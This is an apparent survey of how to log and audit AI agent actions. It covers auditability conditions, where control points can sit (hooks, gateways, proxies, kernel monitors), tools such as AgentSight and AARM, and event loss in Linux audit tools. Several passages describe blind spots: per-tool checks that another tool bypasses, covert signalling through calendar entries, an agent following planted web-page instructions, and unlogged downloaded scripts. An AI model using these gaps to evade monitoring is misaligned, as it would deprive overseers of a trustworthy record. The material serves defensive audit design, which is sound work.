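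The other four conditions depend on integrity, because an auditor who can't trust the record can't rely on anything in it. Policy checks also need both the actions and their context. Responsibility is a separate question, since an auditor may establish that an email broke a rule without learning who caused the agent to send it.

Nian and colleagues also define ways to measure the conditions, and they separate the presence of evidence from its quality. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the share of necessary fields that are preserved for the logged actions. A log that lists every tool call but omits the inputs, results and callers would score perfectly on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

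Context has a similar pair of measures. One counts the phases of a run that the log covers, such as a retry or an approval, and the other adds up how much is missing. Two logs may each cover nine phases in ten, even if one lacks a single step and the other lacks a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. If the log has no approval entry for an email, either nobody approved it or the approval wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed, and they leave the measurement problem open.

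A run counts as auditable when the measures pass thresholds that the operator sets. The framework gives no guidance on setting them, so an operator could call almost any system auditable by choosing low thresholds. It also has no formal proof that five conditions are enough. The supporting argument is that other candidates either limit how a designer may collect evidence, as privacy does, or reduce to one of the five. Timeliness, for example, becomes a measure of how quickly an auditor can detect a violation.

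A control point needs much less than this to make a decision. It needs only the requested action and whatever else its rules mention. It needs context only if a rule refers to the past, as the email rule does, and the user's identity only if a rule depends on it. It doesn't need a protected record. A control point can therefore make every decision correctly and still fail all five conditions.

Even so, Nian and colleagues consider the control point the best place to collect the evidence. Inspecting code before deployment shows only what an agent might do, and reconstruction after an incident is limited to the evidence that survives. A control point can observe actions while the agent runs and create protected records of them. The researchers judge that it can directly support four of the five conditions but only partly support the fifth, responsibility, because it can usually identify the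 component that made the request but not the chain of delegation behind it.

These ratings assume a control point designed to write full records. They are also Nian and colleagues' own judgements, supported by tests of their own tools. The team says it hasn't done a complete audit measuring all five conditions on one deployed system.

### Why more entries can't replace a missing field

The formal result concerns rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user". When an auditor applies such a rule to a log, the answer can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable".

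Under Proposition 1, the answer is "undecidable" if a field that the rule requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide the rule. The proposition assumes that there is at least one such step.

Checking the rule about confidential files requires the type of each operation, the session, the order of events, the file's label and the email's recipient. Suppose a log has four million entries containing everything except the label. Two entries show that the agent read payroll.xlsx and then emailed a client, which broke the rule if the file was confidential but not if it was public. The log would be the same in either case, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Adding more entries without labels would not change this.

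The published proof is shorter. It starts from the set of all fields that the log contains for the relevant steps. A rule is decidable only if this set includes every field the rule requires. One required field is absent, so the rule is undecidable. This follows almost directly from the meanings of "decidable" and "required", and Nian and colleagues say that it "is not a deep result". But it is useful in practice. Before the agent runs, a designer can compare the fields a rule needs with the log's format to find out whether the rule will be checkable.

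The proposition needs care because it treats the required fields as fixed. Suppose the log shows that an agent read a hundred files and sent no email. The agent followed the rule, whatever the labels on the files. But records of reads could help decide whether an agent followed the rule, and all of these lack a required field, so the proposition gives "undecidable". The proposition makes more sense if "required" means "needed for at least some possible runs".

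The proposition also covers only a field that is missing from the whole log. If the log has the label for payroll.xlsx but not for merger-notes.docx, the proposition doesn't apply, but an auditor asking about the merger notes is no better off than if every label were missing. So a log format that passes the designer's comparison can still produce individual entries that are useless.

An auditor may be able to use the file's name in the log to look up the missing label in the file store. That works only if the store keeps old labels, because someone may have reclassified the file since the agent read it. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that has left no trace in any surviving material.

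An auditor can't check a control point's decision from the recorded decision alone. An entry for an email might read "allowed, rule mail-7, policy v12". The control point must have known the label to reach that result, but the entry doesn't include it. If somebody had labelled payroll.xlsx "public" by mistake, the control point would have allowed the email, and the log would contain only correct-looking approvals. An auditor could find the mistake only if the log also contained the label that the control point used. Nian and colleagues argue that compliance becomes mechanically decidable when the policy decision is stored with each call, as the firewall Aegis does, but without the label an auditor could only repeat the control point's answer.

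A stored decision also doesn't help an auditor check a rule that was written later. A regulator might ask next year whether the agent sent health data abroad, and policy v12 may not have mentioned health data or countries. The auditor would then need the facts of each operation. Some rules can't be checked even with complete fields. "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on what a text means, and the proposition doesn't apply to rules like this.

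### Watching where nothing is blocked

If an auditor's future questions are unknown, one response is to watch everything. Tallam (2026) proposes this for company agents in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. The architecture's "reasoning plane" decides what an agent may do, and four other planes carry out the decision through existing controls on the network, identities, the machines where agents run, and data.

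Tallam criticizes common policy engines for evaluating each request independently. Such an engine can't apply the email rule by itself, because at 09:30 it has no record of what happened at 09:05. In Tallam's nearly identical example, an agent that has read confidential content may have to lose the right to send data outside for the rest of the session. Several permitted steps can also add up to a data theft that no single request reveals.

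The proposed control point is therefore present at seven stages of an agent's work: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, writes the tool's inputs, commits the call, and receives the result, and when the system seals the evidence record. Existing systems most often intervene at the commit, where the call leaves the agent's program.

Tallam distinguishes being present at a point from intervening there, and states that the control point "must be present everywhere, even if it enforces nowhere". This is because later decisions may depend on what it observed earlier, and the audit record depends on it observing the whole run.

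The theory of monitors supports the first reason only in part. In the login example from Basin and colleagues, the monitor must observe a failure it can't prevent in order to determine when to block logins. But Schneider's optimisation shows that a monitor can safely ignore any event that wouldn't change its memory. Observing the agent form a plan, for example, doesn't help the control point enforce the email rule. The case for monitoring everywhere therefore has to rest mainly on audit.

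Watching the agent at all seven points would add overhead, though how much is uncertain. The control point would have to intercept and evaluate the agent's work at each point and store the results. Tallam argues that presence at every point "is not a tax", because each observation adds to the context that later decisions use, but this benefit doesn't remove the overhead.

Tallam reports that a reference implementation of the policy engine's core reaches decisions in single-digit microseconds, so evaluating rules seems fast. Intercepting a live agent and storing its records each add separate overhead, and durable storage slowed Xu's runtimes considerably.

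The overhead also depends on what counts as a step. Schneider considers a monitor whose rules may refer to any part of a program's state, which would have to act on every machine instruction because each one changes that state. Tallam avoids this by dividing up the agent's loop of planning and acting. But a single tool call may start a script that opens thousands of files between the commit and the result, and the seven points don't separate those file operations.

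Some of the seven points are hard to reach in practice. Tallam considers plan formation the most valuable place to intervene, but acknowledges that most current agent programs expose it least explicitly. In an agent with no separate planner, the plan is only the text the model is about to write.

Tallam makes four correctness claims about the architecture, including one about the coverage of the control point and one about the sufficiency of the evidence. Tallam argues for these claims from the structure of the design and says they are not formally proved. In tests of the engine's core, every trial left enough evidence to reconstruct the run. Nobody has yet tested the whole system on a live agent benchmark, so the requirement to watch the entire run is best read as a design principle supported by a reasonable argument.

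### Selecting events before or after recording

Operating system designers faced the same choice in the 1980s. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) explained how to meet the US Department of Defense's audit requirements, which let each installation choose which events to keep.

Under pre-selection, an administrator chooses in advance which events the system records. This may improve performance, but nobody can easily predict which events will matter later, and the guide warns that the loss from leaving them out would be impossible to determine. Under post-selection, the system records everything and the auditor picks out the relevant entries afterwards. The auditor can then investigate questions that nobody expected, but writing and storing a very large log may slow the system down. The guide adds that analysing a total record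 would be difficult and time-consuming.

In the guide's example, an auditor should be able to list every time a user named John used the system, every time anyone opened a file about a nuclear reactor, and every time John opened that file. The same events are enough to produce all three lists if each entry names both the user and the file. The guide calls for enough information to reconstruct the complete sequence of security-relevant events, which the variable has_read cannot provide.

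Pre-selection removes whole entries, while a poor log format removes one field from all of them. An agent's operator can control the two separately. Proposition 1 suggests that the known rules determine a minimum set of fields. The operator can then record those fields for every operation the control point checks, including those it allows, and select entries later, when someone has a question. For the four requests in the email example, this would mean four short entries with the time, session, user, operation, file or recipient, label and decision, without needing a copy of the payroll.

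The 1980s criteria also required systems of class B2 and above to be able to audit events that could be used in covert storage channels, which enforcement couldn't fully stop. In such a channel, one program signals to another by changing something both can observe, such as whether a file exists. Each operation may be permitted, so checking accesses individually wouldn't block the signal. The guide sets the limit at channels that carry more than ten bits per second, and recommends the ability to audit much slower ones. An agent could signal in a similar way by creating a harmless-looking calendar entry that an outsider can see, and a record of permitted operations would be the place to look for it.

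Sometimes the decision needs information that the record should leave out. A login check needs the password, but the guide recommends keeping passwords out of the audit trail. It also recommends leaving out unrecognised usernames from failed logins, because people sometimes type their password in the username field. Leaving these out makes break-ins harder to detect and intruders harder to identify, so the guide allows them to be recorded on terminals with clearly separated fields, where the mistake is less likely. The same problem arises when an agent puts an access key in the inputs of a tool call. The control point may have to read the key to check the request, but if the record contains a full copy of the inputs, anyone who later reads it can use the key.

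## What does the record contain at each place where the control point can stand?

A control point can record only the information that reaches it, which depends on where it stands. An auditor may want the user's request, the command the agent ran, the files that command opened and the response from a remote server, but no single place receives all of these. The usual places are a hook inside the agent's program, a gateway for tool calls, a network proxy, the operating system's kernel, and the service that receives the agent's request.

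A hook is a point at which the agent's program runs an extra program the operator has chosen, for example just before each tool call. A network proxy relays a machine's outgoing connections. The kernel is the core of the operating system. Other programs make system calls to it to open files, start further programs and use the network.

### One task in five logs

Suppose a user, d.chen, tells a coding agent to "run the test suite and upload the report". The agent makes two tool calls. The first runs "npm test", the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The second sends the file report.html to a website where the team keeps its test reports. Both tools belong to an MCP server on the agent's machine, with a gateway in front of it. One of the tests also reads a settings file and sends timing data to stats.example, which neither the user nor the model mentioned. The five logs might contain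 these entries:

```
HOOK in the agent's program
10:02:11  session s-9  call c-1  user d.chen  folder /work/shop
          run_command "npm test"        ALLOWED
10:02:49  session s-9  call c-1         finished after 38 s
10:02:55  session s-9  call c-2  user d.chen  folder /work/shop
          upload_report report.html     ALLOWED
10:02:57  session s-9  call c-2         finished after 2 s

GATEWAY
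10:02:11  request r-301  agent build-2, for user d.chen
          run_command "npm test"        ALLOWED  rule dev-1, policy v12
10:02:49  request r-301  SUCCEEDED      "212 tests passed"
10:02:55  request r-302  agent build-2, for user d.chen
          upload_report report.html     ALLOWED  rule dev-6, policy v12
10:02:57  request r-302  SUCCEEDED      "stored as report 7741"

NETWORK PROXY
10:02:31  from 192.0.2.8  to stats.example     ALLOWED   1 KB sent
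10:02:56  from 192.0.2.8  to reports.example   ALLOWED  84 KB sent

KERNEL (seven entries out of several thousand)
10:02:11  process 4107, parent 3980   start    npm test
10:02:12  process 4110, parent 4107   start    node run-tests.js
10:02:30  process 4133, parent 4110   read     /work/shop/settings.env
10:02:31  process 4133, parent 4110   connect  203.0.113.7
10:02:48  process 4110, parent 4107   write    /work/shop/report.html
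10:02:56  process 3980, parent 1      read     /work/shop/report.html
10:02:56  process 3980, parent 1      connect  198.51.100.20

REPORT SERVICE
10:02:56  account ci-uploads  new report for "shop", 84 KB  STORED as 7741
```

The user asked for two things, and the hook and the gateway each list two operations. The proxy lists two connections, but only one was for the upload. The settings file appears only in the kernel's log. Only the service's own entry confirms that it stored the report, because the gateway's entry records whatever the upload tool returned.

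| Place | What one record contains | What it can't show | What must hold for every operation to pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's program | Tool, inputs, session, folder, user; later the result | What a program does once a tool has started it | The agent's program runs the hook for every tool and waits for the answer |
| Gateway | Tool, inputs, caller, decision, rule, the tool's reply | What happens behind the tool; the user's own words, unless the agent's program passes them on | Every tool is behind the gateway, and the agent has no other route or password to what the tools reach |
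| Network proxy | Time, machine, destination, amount of data | Local files and programs; the tool call behind a connection | The network blocks every connection that doesn't use the proxy |
| Kernel | Process, its parent, the system call, the file or address | The user's request, the tool's name, the content of encrypted traffic | All of the work runs on the monitored machine, and the monitor covers every relevant kind of system call |
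| Receiving service | Account, request, result | Requests that something stopped earlier; operations elsewhere; the person behind a shared account | The operation concerns this service, and the service checks every way in |

### Hooks in coding agents

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a log that the software company built after it gave hundreds of its developers an AI agent and found it had no record of the agent's actions. The log uses the hooks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A script of about 280 lines runs at each hook and writes one entry. In the two months after the rollout in May, the script recorded over 13 million events on more than 1,100 machines.

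Elastic's sample entry is for the command "npm test -- --watch=false". It gives the time, user, machine, model, session, tool and command, but the final status, duration and file fields are empty. The hook that writes this entry runs before the command, so there is no status or duration yet, and another hook writes a separate entry afterwards. A test suite opens many files, but the file field is empty because Cursor passes on a shell command as a line of text.

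Cursor waits for the hook's response before shell commands, MCP calls, file reads and the start of sub-agents, so Elastic could have used these hooks to refuse operations, but it uses them only to record. The script approves each request before it writes anything, so that a logging fault can't hold up a developer. If the script crashes without responding, Cursor lets the operation go ahead by default. So when the script fails, the operation still runs but is missing from the record.

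Elastic's entries leave out file contents, prompts and the model's replies, which made it easier to tell developers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. Hooks in other products supply more. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the data passed to a hook before a tool call includes the session, the current folder, the permission mode and the tool's full inputs, including the new text if the agent is about to write a file. Claude Code runs hooks before and after every tool call except EndConversation, according to Anthropic's current page. It can also export a separate stream of events. Niemi, writing on Elastic's website, lists one event that records whether a tool was approved automatically or by the user, and another that records whether the tool succeeded.

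Elastic also learned from its log that its developers' agents were using more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Before it had the hooks, its list included only the servers people remembered to mention. An operator has to find all the servers its agents use before it can route every tool call through a gateway.

### Checks that cover a single tool

A hook that runs for every tool covers more than a check built into one tool. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI enforce their limits. They ran each agent in a fresh, isolated container and judged the result by inspecting the container rather than relying on the tool's output. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, so the result depended on the program's checks rather than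 the model's caution.

They found that checks on file locations and network destinations are built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole process. Each check covers only operations that go through its own tool, and other tools may lack it. An effect that one tool blocks can therefore still happen through another, and this also occurred in runs with a real model.

The finding is clearest in the permission mode with the fewest restrictions. In more cautious modes, Codex CLI confines commands with a kernel sandbox, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. The results also come from particular versions of the three programs. Li and colleagues ran each real-model setting five times, which they note can't establish that something always happens.

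A "REFUSED" entry in a file tool's log therefore establishes only that one request through that tool failed, not that the file stayed the same. If each tool keeps its own log, an auditor who reads only the file tool's log could conclude that the policy worked when the change had happened anyway. A hook or gateway that covers all tools would at least have an entry for the later call that made the change. The auditor would still have to read past the refusal and compare the log with a record of the file itself.

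### The four architectures of AARM

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out where a control point for agents can stand and what it must record. AARM is a specification from February, not a working system. It describes four architectures:

- A protocol gateway requires only that the agent's program be given a new address for the tools. It covers the tools behind it, but not the agent's own shell, local files or direct web requests.
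- SDK instrumentation is code inside the agent's program, in the same position as a hook. It can receive the user's original request, the conversation and, in some programs, the model's reasoning. It misses any tool that a developer adds later without connecting it.
- A kernel monitor uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. It covers all system calls from the processes it monitors. Sending an email appears there as a connection and some encrypted data.
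- Vendor integration is for agents that run on a vendor's own servers, where the customer controls neither the network, the program nor the machine. Before each tool call, the vendor's system must send the customer's policy service at least the tool, operation, inputs, user and session, and wait for the answer. The customer has to trust the vendor to do this every time.

Errico rates the kernel monitor "very high" for resistance to bypass but "low" for how much meaning it can record. Instrumentation gets "medium" for resistance and "very high" for meaning. The gateway gets "high" for both, although it receives little context about the session. These ratings are one author's judgements of designs, without measurements. The trade-off behind them is that moving code away from the model, out of the agent's program and into the kernel, puts it beyond an ordinary program's reach but removes its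 access to the task.

AARM requires a signed receipt for every action. The receipt combines the fields of a decision record and an outcome record with the permissions involved and the session's context up to that point. The context includes earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data the agent read and, where available, the user's original request. A kernel monitor can't supply that context, so Errico doesn't allow a system that relies on one alone to claim compliance. In AARM, a kernel monitor serves as a backstop to one of the other architectures.

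A gateway can comply alone, even though it doesn't cover the agent's own shell, because an action is defined as an operation that the agent requests from a tool. In the example, a gateway would comply by issuing one receipt for "npm test" and one for the upload, though neither would mention the settings file or stats.example. A receipt for every action is therefore much less than a record of everything that happened.

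### The network proxy and the receiving service

An ordinary network proxy makes a poor main control point, and AARM has no architecture for one. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so in the example the proxy can record that 84 KB went to reports.example but not that the data was a test report. An operator can have the proxy decrypt the traffic if the programs on the machine accept the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then record the request itself, but every password and document in the traffic also passes through it in readable form.

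The proxy records connections that have no tool call of their own. The test's connection to stats.example was one of these, so the gateway's log doesn't include it. But the proxy's entry doesn't identify the agent. Two agents on the same machine both appear as 192.0.2.8 unless each has its own address or proxy login.

The receiving service has the strongest evidence of the outcome because it performs the operation. It can also check requests from agents whose operators have no control point. Errico suggests checking at the service as a fallback for vendor-hosted agents whose vendor offers no hook, because an organisation may not control the agent but does control its own services. A service can achieve complete mediation for its own data if it checks every entrance.

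However, the service's record has no entry for a request that the gateway refused, just as the mail server has none in the email example. The entry in the example names the account "ci-uploads". If forty agents use that account, the entry can't identify d.chen unless the upload tool also sends that name and there is reason to trust it.

### The semantic gap in practice

The gateway's entry for "npm test" accurately records the command, but not what the command did. The command runs whatever the project's configuration file specifies, and the agent may have edited that file, so two identical entries can stand for different operations. The operator could store a hash of the configuration with each entry to show when it had changed, but the log still wouldn't list the files and connections involved.

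The kernel's entries have the opposite weakness. They show that process 4133 read settings.env and connected to 203.0.113.7 a second later. A test that reports its timings would produce the same two entries as a program that steals the settings. Telling them apart requires knowing what d.chen asked for and what the script was meant to do, and system calls don't include either. The read entry also doesn't show whether anything from the file was sent over the connection.

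*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of record on the same workload. One was a trace from Langfuse, which collects the steps that an agent's program reports about itself, and the other came from Agent-Warden, the paper's own eBPF monitor for processes and files. In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a file, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. The Langfuse trace contained the agent's reported steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden recorded the chain from the agent's process through the file to that program, but did not record prompts or model calls.

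All 120 runs, on two types of processor and with two versions of the monitor, reproduced the expected chain. The workload was built to produce that chain, so the runs show that the mechanism works but don't measure how much of an agent's ordinary activity it would capture. The slowdown in a separate stress test averaged between 0.2% and 3.5%.

Agent-Warden also records an operation only after it succeeds, so that failed attempts don't create false links. This is sensible for tracing effects, but it leaves refusals out of the log. A monitor in the kernel can therefore list outcomes in detail without recording any decisions. An operator who wants both has to record the kernel's refusals separately.

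*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) also argues that system-call logs can't attribute events to an agent's actions, but proposes a different remedy. Agents submit typed actions (observe, create, mutate or execute) to PunkGo, a separate component. Its log is easier to read than a list of system calls. But the entry for an "execute" action repeats a hash that the submitter supplied, so "npm test" would still appear as one action, with the submitter providing the evidence of what the command produced.

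### AgentSight and the traffic to the model

Recording both levels at once, and linking them, is the idea behind AgentSight. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, start from the fact that an agent's program has to use the network to reach its model and the kernel to affect the machine. They monitor both with eBPF, without changing the agent's program. The work takes four steps:

1. AgentSight attaches to the encryption library that the agent's program uses, and copies each message to the model before encryption and each reply after decryption.
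2. It records when processes start, open files and make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events of the agent's process and its descendants.
3. A separate program links each reply to the events it caused. It uses the family tree of processes, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply), and matches between the reply's text and the inputs of system calls, such as a shared file name.
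4. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the task.

In the example, the reply containing "npm test" arrives just before process 4107 starts with the same command, so both the time and the text match. The read of settings.env comes nineteen seconds later, and that file's name appears in none of the model's replies. Only the process tree can link the read to the reply, because process 4133 descends from 4107. If someone had started the MCP server separately from the agent, even that link would be missing, because the server's processes wouldn't descend from the agent's and the filter would discard their events.

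Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on an agent that had followed instructions planted in a web page. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly judged that the actions didn't fit the task. The researchers describe the links between replies and events as definitive, but they didn't measure the error rate. AgentSight observes actions but doesn't hold or refuse them, so its record contains no policy decisions.

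AgentSight slowed three programming tasks in Claude Code by an average of 2.9%, based on three runs of each task with it and three without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the measurement on similar tasks, with five runs each, and compared AgentSight with their own monitor, also called AgentLoupe.

| Task | AgentSight, timed by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, timed by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, timed by Bao and colleagues |
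|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two sets of figures for AgentSight differ by up to a factor of four on the same kind of task, but all are under 5%. With so few runs, small differences may come from variation in the model's reply time and number of steps. The second model works in the background, so these timings are poor evidence of how many resources its analysis uses.

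### Joining the records

Within one log, the safest way to match a call with its result is by an identifier they share. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing security faults in agents, joins events only if they carry the same call identifier. It doesn't join them on close timing, the same tool name or similar text, because two calls to one tool may overlap and finish in the opposite order. If the agent's program supplies no identifier, AgentTriage creates one before the call and keeps it until the result arrives. A retry gets a new identifier.

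The log format in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires an identifier for each session and has an optional field for the parent session that started it. Without that field, a sub-agent's work looks like an independent task. Anthropic says Claude Code's traces, which are still in beta, nest a sub-agent's steps under the tool call that started it. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* links the session, the plan, the tool call and the token that granted permission, so an investigator could list every call that used a certain token after the agent changed its plan.

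Joining logs from different places is harder. In the example, the hook records the test run as c-1 and the gateway records it as r-301. The two entries share a command and a time, which is enough to match them unless the agent runs the same tests twice at once. The agent's program can solve this by sending c-1 with the request so that the gateway can record it.

The gateway's and kernel's records share no field that would link request r-301 in the first to process 4107 in the second. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that the correlation "is not automatic" and that the system has to pass stable identifiers into the tools' processes and logs. Here the MCP server could write "r-301 started process 4107". Anything process 4107 or its descendants did, including the read of settings.env, could then be traced to r-301.

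That doesn't work for the upload, because the server sent report.html from its own process, 3980. That process may be handling calls from several agents, so its number doesn't show which agent made the upload. The stored report's number, 7741, can be used instead, since both the gateway and the report service recorded it.

Process identifiers can also mislead:

- The operating system reuses process numbers. A later, unrelated process may also be number 4133, so an entry needs the start time or some other unique value as well. One version of Agent-Warden avoids the problem by attaching its mark to the kernel's own data for the process, which disappears when the process ends.
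- If a parent process ends first, the system assigns its child to a new parent. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may then credit the child's influence to a general system process instead of the one that started it.
- The identifier in the agent's log may name something else. Li and colleagues found that the identifier a coding agent gives to a background task can refer to a wrapper around the process that does the work. A log entry may then state that a task has stopped while the work continues.

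A process tree and a time window also miss effects that come much later. An agent may write a file that another program uses the next day, or that a new session of the same agent reads. Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight can't link this later use to the model's reply, because it happens outside the agent's process tree and long after any time window ends.

AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden both handle this by marking files. When a marked process writes a file, the monitor marks the file, and any program that later opens or reads it receives the mark. Agent-Warden's mark shows only that something descends from the agent's work, while AgentLoupe's identifies the exchange with the model that led to the work, so an auditor can trace a later event back to a particular request.

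Marks can spread to programs and files that the agent had nothing to do with. Suppose a backup program reads report.html that night along with ten thousand other files. The program and the archive it writes now both carry the agent's mark. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new mark at each new prompt and keeping a reference to the old one, but that rule doesn't help with a backup program. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their marks are wrong or missing. Agent-Warden keeps its marks on files only in memory, so a restart erases them.

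*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, takes a more cautious approach. It links records only where it stored an explicit link between them, from the model call through the tool and the decision to the result, and it doesn't trace the whole machine. It also lists the records that a complete chain should contain and flags any that are missing. In the example, the connection to stats.example would remain unexplained and wouldn't be linked to "npm test" until someone found evidence for the link.

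## Which operations are missing from the record?

In the "npm test" example, the gateway's log had no entry for the connection to stats.example, because the gateway received only the tool call that started the tests. Operations go missing for other reasons too, and the reason determines where an auditor should look for traces of the operation.

| Cause | Example | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
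| The operation took a path without a control point | The agent's program opens a database with its own password | The database's log |
| One recorded call contained many operations | A logged shell command runs a script that changes 40 files | The kernel's log, or copies of the files from before and after |
| An earlier permission still applied, so nothing checked this operation | The gateway approves a database connection, and the agent sends 500 queries through it | The database's log |
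| A monitor received the event but left it out of the log | The monitor's buffer overflows during a busy test run | A count of lost events, if the monitor keeps one |
| The operation took place at another company | The agent places an order, and the supplier's system emails a customer | The supplier's log |

A crash between an action and its entry also leaves a hole, though usually only for the operation then in progress.

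The control point can't log an operation that takes another path, whatever its log settings, so the operator has to close that path or find a second source of records. For nested operations, the log contains the call that started them, but that call may reveal very little. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people extend with "skills" written by other users, and found a skill whose definition included a command to download a script and run it immediately. A gateway could log that command and the script's address, but whoever controls the address can change the script at any time, and its code then runs outside any protected record.

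Standing permissions leave gaps in the record when the program logs the grant but not each use. For example, a user might approve a command for all future runs, and the program might log only that approval. Logging every use with a reference to the original grant closes the gap. Claude Code's event stream works roughly this way, since it includes entries for automatic approvals.

A monitor may also leave events out on purpose. *Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on real-time systems, explains how Linux Audit, the logging system built into Linux, chooses which events to record. A filter compares each system call with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts an event in a buffer, and a separate program moves it to the log. A call that matches no rule leaves no entry. An auditor can read the rules to work out what they exclude, but an overflowing buffer loses whatever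 arrives at that moment.

Operations at other companies are the hardest to follow. People routinely copy an agent's output into emails, reports and ticket systems, which strip the data that would identify the agent. Nian and colleagues note that when several companies are involved, perhaps none of them has the complete trace.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues' two measures for actions can put a number on these gaps. The first, the action coverage rate, counts an action as covered if the log contains anything at all about it:

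```
coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field
           -------------------------------------------------
                         all relevant actions
```

For the second, record fidelity, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct each recorded action's effect, calculates what share of them the log contains, and averages the shares across all recorded actions.

Suppose an agent makes one tool call, "bash update-site.sh". The script changes 40 files and makes three network requests. The gateway logs the time, the caller, the command and the folder, but not the result. If an auditor needs all five fields, the fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. The coverage depends on what counts as a relevant action:

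| What counts | All relevant actions | In the gateway's log | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Tool calls, file changes and network requests | 44 | 1 | 2.3% |
| File changes and network requests | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| Network requests | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Every row describes the same log of the same run. Nian and colleagues list tool calls, external requests and file operations as relevant actions, which would give 2.3%, but they let each deployment decide which actions are relevant. They also set both scores to 1 for a run with no relevant actions, so an operator who declares that no actions are relevant gets a perfect result.

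A single command can have a large effect on the coverage score. Suppose the agent makes 99 other calls that day, and each changes one file that the log names. The log then covers all 100 tool calls but only 99 of the 142 file changes and network requests, or 70%. The 43 missing operations all come from update-site.sh.

Coverage and fidelity can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the operator adds a network proxy that logs the time, destination and size of each request, but not its content or the process that made it. If tool calls, file changes and network requests all count, coverage rises from 1 to 4 out of 44, or 9%. Fidelity falls from 0.8 to 0.65, because each of the three new entries has only three of the five fields an auditor needs. An operator judged on fidelity alone would therefore score higher without the proxy, even though the proxy improves the record.

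It is also unclear whether the gateway's one entry covers the operations inside the script. Under the formal definition, an entry can be a partial observation of several steps, and a step counts as covered if at least one of its fields can be recovered. The entry for update-site.sh gives the caller and the approximate time of everything the script did. If those are two of the five fields needed for each file change and network request, coverage is 44 out of 44 and fidelity is about 0.41. The same entry can therefore be reported as 2% coverage with good fidelity or full coverage with poor fidelity. A published coverage rate means little without the fidelity, the list of relevant actions and the rule for nested operations.

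Both measures weight every action equally. If one of the three network requests carried customer records and only that request was missing from the log, coverage would still be 43 out of 44, or 98%.

Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone. If update-site.sh had changed 4,000 files instead of 40, the gateway's entry would have been identical. Serial numbers help only a little. A jump from entry 812 to 815 shows that two entries have disappeared, but an operation that never reached the logger leaves no gap in the numbering.

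The total number of operations has to come from a source independent of the record. An auditor can compare copies of the folder from before and after the run, which will show the changed files but not a file that the script altered and then restored. A second log can supply some of the missing operations. A tester can also run a program whose operations are known in advance and count the entries it leaves in the record.

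### Events lost under load

Researchers have used known workloads to measure how many events operating-system audit tools lose. For *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich chose simple test programs so that they could predict the number and type of system calls. One program, postmark, imitates a mail server's file operations. Another repeatedly starts the same tiny program, as shell scripts often do.

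The researchers first ran single-threaded tests on a two-core machine. CamFlow, a research tool, failed to record about two-thirds of the file creations and deletions in postmark. When the researchers slowed the program by inserting pauses, CamFlow missed fewer operations, which confirmed that speed was the main cause. CamFlow's logging process stayed overloaded until they slowed the two test programs by factors of 8 and 16. They later tested more tools on a 12-core machine.

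*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, published a year earlier, tested whether larger buffers would solve the problem. It gave three tools the largest buffers they could use without crashing the system, then ran a program that generated 1.6 million events per second on each core.

| Tool | Load | Events lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVBPF | postmark, one thread | about 98% | Sekar and colleagues |
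| CamFlow | postmark, one thread | about 66% | Sekar and colleagues |
| Linux Audit | postmark, one thread | none, but the program ran 8 times slower | Sekar and colleagues |
| Tetragon and Tracee | postmark, 12-core machine | about 90% | Sekar and colleagues |
| Sysdig | postmark, 12-core machine | about 60% | Sekar and colleagues |
| Sysdig | the worst of seven workloads, 12-core machine | over 95% | Sekar and colleagues |
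| eAudit | about 17 million calls per second over 12 cores | none | Sekar and colleagues |
| Linux Audit | 1.6 million events per second per core | 99% | *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) |
| Sysdig | 1.6 million events per second per core | 88% | *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* |
| LTTng | 1.6 million events per second per core | 52% | *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* |

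The table doesn't rank the tools, because the machines, settings and loads differed. CamFlow and PROVBPF, for instance, ran inside a virtual machine. Sekar and colleagues also aren't sure that Tetragon and Tracee were meant to log every system call.

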